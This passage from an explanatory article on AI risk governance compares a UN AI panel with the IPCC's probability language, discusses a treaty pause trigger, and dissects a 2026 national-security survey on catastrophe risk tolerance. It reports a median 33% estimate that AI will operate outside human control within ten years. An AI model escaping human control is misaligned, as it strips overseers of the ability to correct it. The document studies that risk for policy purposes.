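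The panel warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Neither its executive summary nor its main review of the evidence gives a probability for such an outcome, so readers cannot tell whether the members think it is closer to 0.1% or 10%. No treaty could use these findings as a numerical trigger, but governments that disagree about the probability can all accept the report.

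The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research on global warming, states probabilities in fixed terms. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The IPCC separately rates its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. It normally gives a likelihood only when confidence is high.

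This practice partly addresses Lohn's complaint that a probability doesn't show how much experts know. But if the UN panel adopted it, the panel would probably have to leave out the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, because the evidence is thin and experts disagree. The terms are also too coarse for rare disasters. An extinction risk of 9% would be "very unlikely", which sounds reassuring, and "exceptionally unlikely" would describe both 0.9% and 0.002%.

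Governments have much more control over the IPCC's findings than over the UN panel's. Representatives of 195 states approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and the whole process takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues. Approval makes it harder for governments to disown the findings later, but it also lets them soften unwelcome ones. Critics have accused the IPCC of being too optimistic about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise.

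| Body | Who controls the findings | Timing | Effect on governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Scientists write, governments approve the summary | Every five to seven years | Informs them |
| UN panel on AI | 40 members serving in a personal capacity | First report in 2026, full report due in 2027 | Informs them |
| Safety institutes under the conditional treaty | The institutes | During training | Requires them to enforce a pause |

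Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to involve governments closely, as the IPCC does, and wanted a separate group of independent scientists to report every year on advanced AI. The UN instead let its panel's members decide the content of their reports. That was probably the better choice for a field that changes every few months, but it means no government has endorsed what the panel says.

Line-by-line approval would work badly for a number that triggers a pause, because a government whose own programme was at stake could hold out for a figure just below the limit. Scientists working independently could avoid that pressure, but governments would then have to obey a number they had no part in approving. As a compromise, governments could agree on the limit and the procedure in advance and leave the individual judgements to the scientists. The conditional treaty comes close to this, but it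 also leaves the limit to the scientists.

### Where national security officials draw the line

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed national security specialists with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The 111 respondents, 87% of whom had worked for the US government, answered between 30 April and 15 July. They estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, they were also asked how high a risk of catastrophe society should tolerate to gain the economic and strategic advantages of leading in AI.

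The main result was that 34 of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions (61%) put the risk at or above their own limit. These 34 make up 31% of all respondents, and many of the others had said they were too unsure to set a limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), omits this qualification and reports that a majority of national security experts see the risk as at or above their tolerance.

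The phrase "at or above" also combines two groups. Of the 56, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% put it in the same range and 39% put it lower. Whether the 16% think the danger is too great depends on how the limit is worded. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in one place that respondents gave the maximum risk society should accept, so a risk in the same range may be tolerable. Their caption to a chart of the answers describes the limit as the probability at which pursuing AI leadership would be *unacceptable*, so a risk in the same range is already too high. The safest reading is that 25 people clearly thought the risk exceeded their limit and 22 clearly thought it didn't.

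The limits varied widely. The largest group, 35%, would accept only a risk below 1%. Another 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept 20% or more, and 24% declined to name a figure. The limit in Time would allow about 0.05% between 2026 and 2050, so even the strictest option, below 1%, could be up to twenty times as lenient. If officials from one country can't agree within a factor of twenty, rival governments seem unlikely to agree on a single number.

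These respondents don't represent the US government, let alone other countries. The organisers recruited them through professional networks, which probably favoured people who already considered AI important. Respondents also may not want a pause even if the risk exceeds their limit, because they may doubt that one would work or fear that China would ignore it.

The survey also shows how unclear "loss of control" is as a trigger. The median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, more than 1,600 times what the limit in Time allows for one model. Yet most of the same people thought a catastrophe with 10 million deaths by 2050 was less than 10% likely. As the Institute for Security and Technology describes the question, people would have no way to regain control, so many respondents must have been imagining a permanent loss of control that would not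 kill millions, at least before 2050. (Its press release also says that 33% of respondents expected this to happen, which is a different claim from a median of 33%.)

Respondents agreed far more about what AI should never do. Asked about possible red lines, 96% said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 70% said that AI should not start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that deciding which actions to forbid regardless of the risk may be more urgent than deciding how much risk to accept. Governments can agree on such rules without agreeing on a probability, and each can explain them to its own public. Checking compliance would still be difficult, because a country that keeps its nuclear command systems secret is unlikely to let a rival inspect the software.
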